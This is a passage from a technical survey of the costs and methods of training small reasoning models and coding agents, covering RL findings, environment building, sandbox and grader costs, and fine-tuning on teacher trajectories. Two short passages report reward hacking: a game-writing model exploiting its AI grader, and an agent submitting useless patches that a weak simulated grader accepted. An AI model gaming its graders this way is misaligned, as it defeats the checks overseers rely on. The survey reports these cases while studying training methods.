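Researchers disagree about how much these models learned from the cheap training and how much they could already do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that s1's reasoning was "latent in pretrained weights", since 1,000 examples were enough to bring it out. Only 53.6% of those examples ended in a correct answer, which fits that view. The model seems to have learned how to approach a problem more than it learned mathematics. Wang and colleagues suspect the same of Tina. Its best version came just before the measures of answer format became unstable, which suggests to them that training mainly taught the model how to lay out an argument.

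Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning creates new ability by checking whether trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of university-level problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 very hard school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did let models solve new problems.

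In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding wrong answers and 21.4 for rewarding answers at random. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained nothing from these spurious rewards or got worse.

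Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to work through maths problems by writing Python code that it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, whatever the reward. The researchers think this happens because the training method limits how far one update can change the model, and the limit happens to favour behaviour that is already common.

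Other researchers suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Low starting scores probably also exaggerate the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reports that Qwen's base models do much worse with its official chat format, so some of the later improvement may only reverse that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which costs nothing.

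Leaked test problems can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic problems generated for the study. One version came from the end of general training and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more carefully chosen data. In each of 16 runs, both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later version had produced the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Everything else was the same, so the difference must lie in the models. Results varied a lot between runs, and random rewards are not a practical way to train a model.

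In the same study, two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% before training. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best from the other reached 55%. A base model's current score can therefore be a very poor guide to how much cheap training will improve it.

Reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it gets some help. The usual method compares several attempts at the same problem and adjusts the model according to how each did against the others:

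advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model was shown a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

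This fits what Yue and colleagues found. New ability came mostly from the teacher, and reinforcement learning made it reliable. VibeThinker is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues argue that memorised answers can't explain its scores, because Alibaba released the base model in September 2024 and VibeThinker also scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, which came later. The dates rule out the base model as a source of memorised AIME 2025 answers, but not the data Xu and colleagues gathered for their own training, which they had to screen for overlaps with the tests. The dispute over where the ability came from matters less to users than to theorists. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right, so training that makes it succeed most of the time is worth paying for.

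### From answering questions to using tools

A reasoning model answers one short question, while a coding agent may call tools for up to 100 turns in its own container. The agent's rollouts are often at least three times as long as the average attempt by the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

All this slows reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. A training step for Tina usually took less than a minute on two GPUs, compared with about 20 minutes in NVIDIA's early experiments with coding agents, although NVIDIA's steps included far more attempts.

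Small reasoning models have kept improving. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 3 billion parameters that scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. That is about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 200 times its size, and well above most small models. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 84.0%. On 32 new problems from LeetCode, a site that runs programming contests, VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. On GPQA Diamond, though, it scored 70.2%, far behind Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9%.

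The LeetCode problems are self-contained, and the model writes each program in one go. Repairing a bug in a large project takes other skills, and a model that is excellent at maths can lack them. Qwen3-32B scores 81.4% on AIME 2024, slightly more than VibeThinker-1.5B, yet it solved only 3.4% of command-line tasks before Pi and colleagues trained it.

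## Tasks, test environments and grading

The cheap reasoning models were trained on maths problems with answers that a program could check. Coding agents need environments instead, often thousands, and building these can cost far more than training the model.

### How to build an environment automatically

As in the Django example, an environment for a coding agent combines a written issue, a container and tests. The container starts from a container image, which is a saved disk with the project's old code and every library it uses. A developer can start any number of identical containers from one image. A script runs the tests and reports the result. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes the Scale-SWE collection, in which each task also has commands that remove the project's later history from the container so that an agent can't look up the real fix there.

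Setting all this up by hand is slow. *RepoForge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-Gym, an early collection of about 2,400 tasks, took over 200 hours of manual work.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe how they automated the work for OpenSWE, a free collection of 45,320 environments. They gathered pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from Python projects on GitHub, and kept those that came with a written issue and changed more than the tests. Agents running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 then turned the pull requests into environments:

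1. One agent reads the project's setup instructions and notes the versions and test commands it needs.
2. Another writes a Dockerfile, the recipe for the container image.
3. Another writes the script that runs the tests, adding new tests where the original ones miss part of the issue.
4. A program builds the image and runs the script twice. The script must fail with only the tests added, and pass once the real fix is added too.
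5. A last agent reads the logs. If something went wrong, it explains the problem to whichever agent can correct it, and the cycle repeats. If the script passed, it checks that the tests really ran, because a badly written script can report success without running anything.

This worked for about 8% of the 572,114 pull requests. Others failed for reasons such as conflicting libraries, software that was no longer available online, or a fix that didn't change any test result. Installing a project is easier than turning it into a valid task. *EnvAgent* (2026), which only had to get scientific software running, succeeded with 36 to 49 of 54 projects, depending on the language model.

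### What OpenSWE cost

Fu and colleagues estimate the cost of construction as follows:

| Item | Total | Per environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $865,000 | $19.08 |
| Storage | $13,000 | $0.29 |
| CPUs | $7,000 | $0.15 |
| Network | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Hosting the container images | $3,000 | $0.07 |
| Total | $891,000 | $19.66 |

GPUs account for 97% of the total. Fu and colleagues don't say what the GPUs ran, but it was presumably DeepSeek-V3.2, since building containers and running tests needs only CPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $865,000 would rent about 1,800 GPUs for ten days. The estimate is for a ten-day run, but the paper's main text gives the construction time as about two weeks, so the real cost may have been higher.

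Most of this money went on failed attempts. Each pull request cost about $1.56 to try, but only about one in thirteen attempts succeeded, so each finished environment cost $19.66. AI companies mostly pay far more, $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. At $200 each, 45,320 tasks would cost about $9 million.

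Many of the finished environments were still poor training material. In some, the tests didn't match the issue, and in others the issue already named the file and the text to change. To find the useful ones, Fu and colleagues had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times, and kept successful trajectories only from tasks it solved once or twice. They did the same with SWE-rebench, an older free collection. This cost another $576,000, mostly for the model's tokens, and left about 13,000 trajectories from roughly 9,000 environments. The whole project cost about $113 per trajectory, over 200 times the estimated $0.52 for a trajectory made with the SWE-smith method.

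The $1.47 million total excludes staff and the final training, which probably cost little by comparison. Fu and colleagues made five passes over the data. Even if all 13,000 trajectories had filled the 128,000-token limit, training a 72-billion-parameter model would have taken about 2,500 H100-hours, or $6,900 at $2.74 an hour. This estimate uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which omits some of the extra computation that very long texts require. Including it might double the figure.

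They trained two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on the new data, on SWE-rebench alone and on both together, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds:

| Training data | 32B, SWE-agent | 32B, OpenHands | 72B, SWE-agent | 72B, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 51.4% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 59.8% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 60.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

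The smaller model scored 8 to 12 points higher when trained on the new environments than on the free ones. The gap was only 2.6 points for the larger model, so a team with enough computing power to train it could have got most of the benefit without building any environments. Fu and colleagues credit the quality and variety of their environments, but OpenSWE is also more than twice the size of SWE-rebench, which may explain part of the difference.

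### The cost of running sandboxes

Every rollout needs its own running container. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) present a recipe for training small models to work on the command line. They estimate that one reinforcement learning run of their 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,150 in sandboxes rented from the company Daytona. They ran the containers on their own cluster instead.

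The run had 500 steps, each with 32 rollouts on each of eight tasks, for a total of 128,000 rollouts. Sandboxes therefore cost at most 2.5 cents per rollout. The actual cost per rollout is lower because the program discards and replaces any group whose rollouts all earned the same reward, so it ran more than 128,000. For roughly 40% of tasks, every attempt failed.

Even at a few cents per rollout, sandboxes are a large part of the budget. The run used eight H100 machines for one to two days. If each machine had eight GPUs, the compute would cost about $4,200 to $8,400 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the sandboxes would add 37% to 75% to that. The research as a whole would have cost much more, because Ivison and colleagues compared 13 collections of tasks by training the same model on each. If every run cost the same, the sandboxes alone would come to about $41,000.

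Disks can still be a bottleneck for teams that own their machines. Chen and colleagues put the disk space for a running container at about 7 gigabytes, so 128 containers need nearly 900 gigabytes, and CPUs can sit idle waiting for the disk. They reduced the storage by having 7,304 tasks share 937 images. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) separates tasks with operating system features instead of containers. Unreliable sandboxes can also ruin a training run. Ivison and colleagues found that fixing theirs could let a model train smoothly for 1,000 steps instead of collapsing after 300.

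### Grading with another model

Good tests are hard to write, even though they are cheap to run. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review 14,601 tasks that another model had generated. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and only 7.7% as having no faults. They then used it to repair most of the faulty tasks, which improved the trained model's scores.

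Ordinary tests can't grade some tasks. A program can check that a web page loads, but not whether a game on it is enjoyable or even playable. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to write small browser games. Their grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, played each game for up to eight turns, judged the result of every move from screenshots, and then scored the game.

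At each of 40 training steps the model wrote five versions of 16 games, so the grader had to play 3,200 games in all. At $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, the bill was:

| Part of the grading | Tokens read per game | Tokens written per game | Cost per game | Cost over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing | 60,340 | 2,040 | $0.145 | $465 |
| Judging each move | 43,440 | 5,690 | $0.155 | $496 |
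| Final score | 8,490 | 1,550 | $0.036 | $114 |
| Total | 112,270 | 9,280 | $0.336 | $1,075 |

The grader was also the slowest part of the run. The provider limited how fast the team could send requests, so grading took about 40 minutes per step, or 26.7 hours in total. Wang and colleagues report 26.7 B200 GPU-hours for generating the games and updating the model, which would cost about $254 at the November price of $9.52 per GPU-hour. But they trained on a machine with eight B200s, and renting it while the grader worked would add another 213 GPU-hours, or about $2,000, nearly twice the cost of the grader's tokens.

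They also tried running an open-weight grader, Qwen3.8-27B, on four of the eight GPUs. That run took about 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours, and needed no outside grader. This is cheaper for a team that has to pay for the whole machine anyway.

Training with a poor grader can leave a model almost no better than before. Wang and colleagues had people rate more than 70 games and measured how closely different graders agreed with those ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.07 when it only read the code. Among the graders that played the games, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.61, Qwen3.8-27B 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.81. Training with Qwen3.6-27B as the grader raised the model's overall score on a benchmark of browser games only from 68.8 to 68.9, while training with GPT-5.6 Terra raised it to 75.3.

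Even GPT-5.6 Terra had a weakness that the model learned to exploit, a problem known as reward hacking. The games worked better, but their score for appearance fell from 81.5 to 71.3. Wang and colleagues corrected this by comparing each game with one written by GPT-5.5 and subtracting points if it looked worse. The $1,075 doesn't include these comparisons, for which the grader also had to play the reference games. Playing 640 of them at the same price would add about $215.

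Grading is far cheaper when the model only has to read a patch. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent first studies the project and writes a list of criteria for each task, at a median cost of $0.29 or $0.90. Judging a patch against the list then costs about half a cent. Judging 128,000 rollouts, as in the Tmax run, would cost about $670, compared with $43,000 at the price of grading the browser games.

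### Build, reuse or do without tests

A developer who wants tasks with executable tests can build new ones or download a free collection:

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Storage | Cost to its builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | 6 TB | over 200 hours of work |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 10 | 4 TB | – |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | 295 GB | $1,360 and 20 hours of work |
| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 3,500 | – | – |
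| OpenSWE | 45,320 | 12,800 | – | $891,000 |

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced tasks so cheaply because it reversed the usual order and set up each project before creating the tasks. The team got one recent version of the project running, planted hundreds of bugs in it and kept those that broke a test. All the tasks from a project share one container image. The cost was 2.7 cents per task, but this includes written issues for only 10,000 of the bugs. Writing issues for the rest would add roughly $1,000.

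The cheapest bugs were nearly as useful as the most expensive ones. Yang and colleagues made some by automatic edits, such as deleting a condition, which cost nothing. They made others by having a language model undo real pull requests, at 5.5 cents per try. A small Qwen model trained on about 500 trajectories solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified when the trajectories came from the free bugs and 9.2% when they came from the others, a difference well within the margin of error. However, planted bugs come from far fewer projects than OpenSWE's tasks, and a typical one changes only five lines.

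Automatic construction is also spreading beyond bug fixing. Barber and Denain put the price of a website replica for agents to practise on at about $20,000. *WebAnything* (2026) reports a median of $1.60 in model calls to build one automatically, excluding the cost of running browsers. The two may differ in quality, since one researcher told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated replicas are too buggy to use.

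The remaining option is to do without executable tests. SERA, for example, compares patches instead of running them. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces most of the container with models. The agent still reads and edits real files, but when it runs a program, one model predicts the output, and when it submits a patch, another predicts the test results. This set-up raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.2% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on 5,700 simulated trajectories worked about as well as fine-tuning on the same number from real containers (52.2% and 51.4%, respectively).

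The simulated grader agreed with the real tests only 75% to 77% of the time. That was accurate enough for stable training, but with a less accurate version the agent learned to submit short, useless patches that the grader wrongly accepted. Simulation also moves work from cheap CPUs to expensive GPUs. It mainly appeals to developers because it lets them use projects that won't install, which matters when 92% of pull requests fail to become environments.

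Sun and colleagues still depended on containers that others had built, because they trained their simulators on real runs in free collections, including R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. Fu and colleagues also used SWE-rebench alongside their own tasks. They then published OpenSWE's environments and the software that made them, so other teams can start from these without paying any of the $891,000.

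The next team still has to get the collection working on its own machines. About 12% of SWE-rebench's tasks failed on Fu and colleagues' system even with the correct fix. A free collection can also become too easy as models improve. Gemini 3 Flash solves 92% of Endless Terminals, a free set of command-line tasks, on the first attempt. When Ivison and colleagues trained on it, their model solved so many tasks on every attempt that they needed up to seven times the minimum number of rollouts to fill a batch, which takes more sandbox and GPU time.

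Some releases remove even the cost of rollouts. Yang and colleagues published their trajectories along with their tasks, so a developer can fine-tune a model on the trajectories and needs containers only to test the result.

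## Fine-tuning on recorded agent runs

Once a developer has tasks and environments, the simplest way to make an agent is to fine-tune the base model (the "student") on a teacher model's recorded runs, or trajectories. Small teams like this method because they can collect the trajectories once and train on them as often as they want. The training is fairly cheap. Running the teacher has cost from about 4 cents to 84 cents per trajectory, depending mostly on the teacher's price and the length of its runs.

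### From a teacher's run to a training example

Suppose a teacher has repaired the Django username bug in 40 steps. The record begins with the instructions and the issue. After that come 40 messages from the teacher, each with some reasoning and a command, and 40 replies from the computer. Turning it into training data usually goes like this:

1. The developer decides whether to keep the record, typically by running the task's tests on the final patch.
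2. A program rewrites the record in the student's format. Each family of models has its own markers for the start of a message and its own way of writing a tool call.
3. The program marks the tokens that the student must learn to predict, which are the teacher's reasoning and commands. The computer's replies stay in the text as context, but the student gets no credit for predicting them.
4. The developer drops or cuts records that exceed the training length, and packs shorter ones together so that the GPUs waste less time.
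5. The student trains on the whole collection several times, usually between three and seven.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

where the sum covers the N tokens that the teacher wrote and p is the probability that the student gives to each one. Lowering the loss makes the student more likely to do what the teacher did in the same situation.

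The teacher's reasoning matters a great deal. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 trajectories, and it scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When they kept only the tool calls, it scored 23.0%, slightly below its 24.4% before fine-tuning. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a closed model as the teacher, because providers often hide the full reasoning.

Cutting long records also needs care. With 3,000 trajectories in each test, the student scored 40.6% when every record fitted into 32,768 tokens, 37.5% when the team cut longer records at random, and 43.0% when the team chose records that only just exceeded the limit. These slightly longer records probably come from harder tasks, and cutting them mostly removes the routine steps of submitting the patch.

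### Why old text dominates the bill

Training covers all 40 of the teacher's decisions in a single pass over the text. Generating those decisions is far less efficient because the teacher takes the growing conversation as input again for each one, though providers usually charge less for the repeated (cached) text.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect on 100 trajectories from SWE-smith, scaled to a length of 32,000 tokens. An average trajectory took 35 calls to the teacher. The teacher wrote 7,700 tokens and read about 24,000 new ones, but it also went back over 749,000 tokens of old conversation. This is how the costs compare for SWE-smith and for SERA, their own method:

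| Cost per trajectory | SWE-smith, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SERA, GLM-4.6 | SERA, GLM-4.5-Air | SERA, rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old conversation (cached) | $0.225 | $0.082 | $0.023 | – |
| New tool results | $0.073 | $0.015 | $0.005 | – |
| Teacher's own text | $0.115 | $0.017 | $0.008 | – |
| Writing the issue | $0.054 | – | – | – |
| All data generation | $0.467 | $0.114 | $0.036 | $0.131 |
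| Training the student | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 |
| Total | $0.523 | $0.170 | $0.092 | $0.187 |

Over half of Claude's $0.41 bill for the run itself was for earlier conversation, which Anthropic charged at a tenth of the normal price. Without that discount, the run would have cost about $2.43. Renting GPUs to run GLM-4.5-Air cost more than buying the same model's output from z.ai, its developer.

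The training cost estimate is plausible. At $2 an hour, $0.056 pays for about 100 seconds on one H100. Three passes over 32,768 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take 19 seconds at the H100's peak speed, so the estimate implies about 19% of peak, which is fairly ordinary.

SERA looks 2.8 to 5.7 times cheaper per trajectory than SWE-smith, but most of the difference comes from the price of the teacher model. If GLM-4.5-Air had attempted SWE-smith's tasks, each trajectory would have cost about $0.15. SERA's price also covers only one attempt, but it needs two to produce the kind of trajectory it mainly trains on. Counting both raises its cost to about $0.13. SERA's main advantage is that it needs no tests.

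### SERA's two attempts

SERA can start from any code that a teacher model can open and edit. A program picks a function at random and prompts the teacher as if the function had a bug of a general type, chosen from a list of 51, though it may have no such bug. The teacher explores the code and improves something, often by tidying the code or its documentation. It then judges whether its change fits the request. It rejects the change in about 2% of cases, and the program tries again.

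Next the teacher writes a description of the change in the style of a GitHub pull request. In a second attempt, it gets the original code and only this description, and tries to make the same change again. The program compares the two patches line by line:

r = lines of the first patch that also appear in the second ÷ lines in the first patch

If the first patch changed eight lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.75. The first patch serves as the reference solution, so no one has to install a test suite or plant a bug.

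Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit from using the check to choose training data. They trained models on up to 7,400 trajectories that passed different thresholds for r, or no threshold, and their best model was trained on unfiltered second attempts. With only three runs per condition, their statistical test came close to finding a difference (p = 0.066), so it could have missed a modest benefit from filtering. They also expect that correct code may matter more once a model has learned the basics of navigating a project and turning a request into an edit.

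Line overlap does track correctness, since models with higher overlap also passed more tests across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. The null result probably arose because a student model can learn a lot from a competent attempt that ends in the wrong patch, much as s1 learned from reasoning that often led to wrong answers.

The choice of teacher model makes more difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, but a student trained on just under 5,000 SERA trajectories scored 30.0% when they came from Claude and 38.5% when they came from GLM. GLM's reasoning is longer and more detailed.

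### What the $2,000 and $1,300 paid for

The best SERA model, trained with GLM-4.6 as the teacher, scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified at 32,000 tokens of context and 54.2% at 64,000. Its training set contained 25,224 trajectories. Multiplying by the unit costs gives much more than the headline price of $2,000:

| What the sum includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 GPU-days at $2 per GPU-hour (the headline) | $1,920 |
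| 25,224 second attempts, with training | $4,290 |
| The same, plus the first attempts they depended on | $7,160 |
| All 72,000 attempts that the team generated with GLM-4.6, plus training | $9,610 |

The headline figure seems to be for a weaker model. Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that $2,000 was enough to beat earlier fully open agents. The best of those, DeepSWE, scored 42.2%. At $0.187 each, $1,920 buys about 10,300 trajectories. The team measured 44.0% with 7,400 trajectories and 46.6% with 16,000, so $2,000 would buy a score of around 45%. They separately put the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model that scored 50.0%, at $9,000, and this is close to the last line of the table.

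An appendix makes this less clear by listing 40 GPU-days of compute and 200,000 training trajectories for the 49.5% model. The 200,000 is the combined size of all the team's data sets. A reasonable budget for repeating the best result is at least $5,000. That would pay for generating 16,000 pairs of attempts and for training on all the second attempts and 9,224 of the first ones. A model trained on that mixture scored 49.0%.

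Because the method needs no tests, a company can use it on its own private code. To try this out, the team trained separate models for Django and two other Python projects, Sympy and Sphinx, on 8,000 trajectories each. GLM-4.5-Air was the teacher:

| Benchmark tasks from | Specialised student | Teacher | Devstral-Small-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 47.6% |
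| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% | 39.0% |

A student with 32 billion parameters thus roughly matched a teacher with 110 billion on two of three projects. A model trained on 10,000 general trajectories scored 45.6% on Django and 48.9% on Sympy, so specialising clearly helped on Django and may have helped slightly on Sympy.

The stated cost is $1,300 per project. At the unit costs, 8,000 trajectories come to about $730 through z.ai or $1,490 on rented GPUs, so $1,300 is reasonable for the training data. But the team generated at least 46,000 trajectories for each project, and most were longer than 32,000 tokens. Generating all of them would have cost at least $2,100 through z.ai or $6,500 on rented GPUs. Another company could stop sooner, but it would still have to generate more trajectories than it trained on.

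The experiment may also overstate how well the method works. Django is public, and Qwen had probably been trained on its code already. The team also used copies of the code from five dates across the period the benchmark's issues cover. They gave the teacher no information about those issues, but the later copies contain fixes for earlier bugs, so the teacher may have opened files that contained some of the right answers. On private code that no model has been trained on, specialising could help more because there is more to learn, or less because the base model starts further behind. The team had no way to test this.

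### CoderForge's $130,000 data set

*CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a much larger project, in which Together AI paid for long runs, several attempts per task and real tests. The company, which rents out GPUs and access to open models, released the trajectories for free. It took 51,201 tasks from three existing collections, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, and so paid nothing to build environments. The teacher, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters called Qwen3-Coder-480B, made eight attempts at most tasks from R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench and four at those from SWE-smith, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

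This produced 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 ended in a patch that passed the tests. The teacher answered 15.64 million calls, during which it read 452 billion tokens and wrote 2.91 billion. About 90.5% of what it read came from the cache. At the stated prices, the bill works out as follows:

| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 409 billion | $0.25 | $102,240 |
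| Read for the first time | 43 billion | $0.50 | $21,520 |
| Written | 2.91 billion | $2.00 | $5,820 |
| Total | 455 billion | | $129,580 |

Together AI rounds this to $130,000. That is 50 cents per attempt, or 84 cents for each trajectory the company kept.

For an average trajectory, the teacher read 1.75 million tokens, although the finished text is about 41,000 tokens long. Cached reading therefore makes up 79% of the bill, and the price of cached tokens affects the total more than any other price. Cached tokens cost half the normal rate here. If they had cost a tenth, as with Claude, the total would have been about $48,000. At z.ai's prices for GLM-4.5-Air, the same number of tokens would have cost about $24,000.

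Failed attempts also took a large share of the money, probably about half. Four in ten attempts failed the tests, and these ran for about a quarter more steps than successful ones, with reading costs rising faster than the number of steps. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the failed attempts would have been good enough to train on, but Together AI trained only on successes and didn't test the alternative.

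The price does not include the cost of sandboxes. The Tmax project's upper estimate for that cost is 2.5 cents per rollout, which would add about $6,500 for 258,134 rollouts.

Together AI then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the successful trajectories, using 64 H100s. The best version scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 23 points above the base model, after 3.13 passes over the data. The company doesn't give the training time or cost, but both can be estimated from the number of tokens:

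6.7 billion tokens × 3.13 passes ≈ 21 billion tokens

21 billion tokens × 6 × 32 billion parameters ≈ 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 2,800 hours for this training. That would cost $7,700 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the 64 GPUs would finish in about 44 hours. The extra computation for long texts could double the cost and the time. Even at $15,000, training would have cost less than an eighth as much as the data.

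The data is free to download, so another team should be able to repeat the result for about $8,000 to $15,000, plus the cost of evaluation. A smaller version with 4 billion parameters scored 43.0% after five passes. Training it would cost roughly $1,500 to $4,000 by the same kind of estimate.

The ten-point gap between CoderForge's 59.4% and SERA's 49.5% can't be credited to the extra spending alone, because CoderForge's training examples ran up to 128,000 tokens, four times SERA's limit, and the two teams used different scaffolds. SERA improved on the base model by 25 points at 32,000 tokens and CoderForge by 23, each measured in its team's own set-up. CoderForge started from a higher score, where gains are harder to make, so SERA's larger gain doesn't show that its cheaper data was better. Together AI also picked the best saved version of its model by score on the same benchmark, which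 probably makes 59.4% slightly too high.

### Choosing which runs to imitate

SERA and CoderForge both train agents to repair Python code. OpenThoughts-Agent, released in June 2026, is an attempt to find out which data makes a good agent more generally. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time. In a typical experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories and tested it on repair and command-line tasks.

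The choice of tasks made the largest difference. Of 95 task sources, SWE-smith's planted bugs gave the best score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, 32.3%, while the worst source gave 0%. For command-line work, the best source was questions from SuperUser, a help site for computer users. A mixture of the best four sources did well on both.

Their comparison of teachers had a more surprising result. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on these benchmarks, but its student was the weakest:

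| Teacher | Student on SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Student on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% |

Hidden reasoning may partly explain this, because SERA's students did so badly without the teacher's reasoning. The best closed model also tends to be an expensive teacher, so a developer can probably save money and get a better agent by choosing an open model instead.

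Longer runs also made better examples, even when the amount of training text was the same. The researchers compared runs of at least five turns with a random selection, using about 145 million tokens of each. The longer runs raised the score on the SWE-bench sample from 19.3% to 24.7%.

Increasing the data from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by making more attempts at each task brought no clear improvement. When Raoof and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite 997 questions from one source into more than 21,000 versions, the larger set raised the score by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. These results cast some doubt on CoderForge's spending, because its pass rates imply that its 155,144 successes came from roughly 35,000 tasks, or between four and five solutions per task.

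The final model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, is Qwen3-32B trained on 100,000 trajectories. The researchers compared it with SERA and with the command-line agent that Pi and colleagues had trained from the same base model, giving each model the better of two scaffolds:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | SERA | Pi and colleagues | OpenThinkerAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 49.4% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
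| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 28.9% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8% | 15.6% | 62.6% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (general research) | 9.7% | 8.7% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| Financial research | 9.3% | 17.3% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Average | 22.8% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 44.8% |

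The researchers hadn't used the last five benchmarks while developing the data, so the gains on them are good evidence that some of the skill transfers. Command-line training seems to transfer especially well. Pi and colleagues' model was far better than SERA at medical and financial tasks, perhaps because almost any computer task can be done in a terminal.

Raoof and colleagues don't give a price for the final training run, and the hardware details they report seem to conflict. One table gives a training time of about five hours on 24 machines, and another lists four GPUs per machine, for a total of 480 GPU-hours. If the final trajectories were as long as those in the five-turn experiment, the run needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Finishing it in 480 GPU-hours would have required over 80% of the GPUs' peak speed, which is implausible. However, a caption mentions H100 machines, which usually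 have eight GPUs. With eight GPUs per machine, the run would have taken 960 GPU-hours at about 41% of peak speed and cost about $2,600 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

The experiments must have cost far more. The paper puts one 10,000-trajectory run at 160 GPU-hours, so 100 of them would take 16,000 GPU-hours and cost about $44,000. Testing the 95 sources also required about 950,000 teacher trajectories, which would cost $34,000 even at SERA's lowest price of 3.6 cents each.

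### How imitation fails

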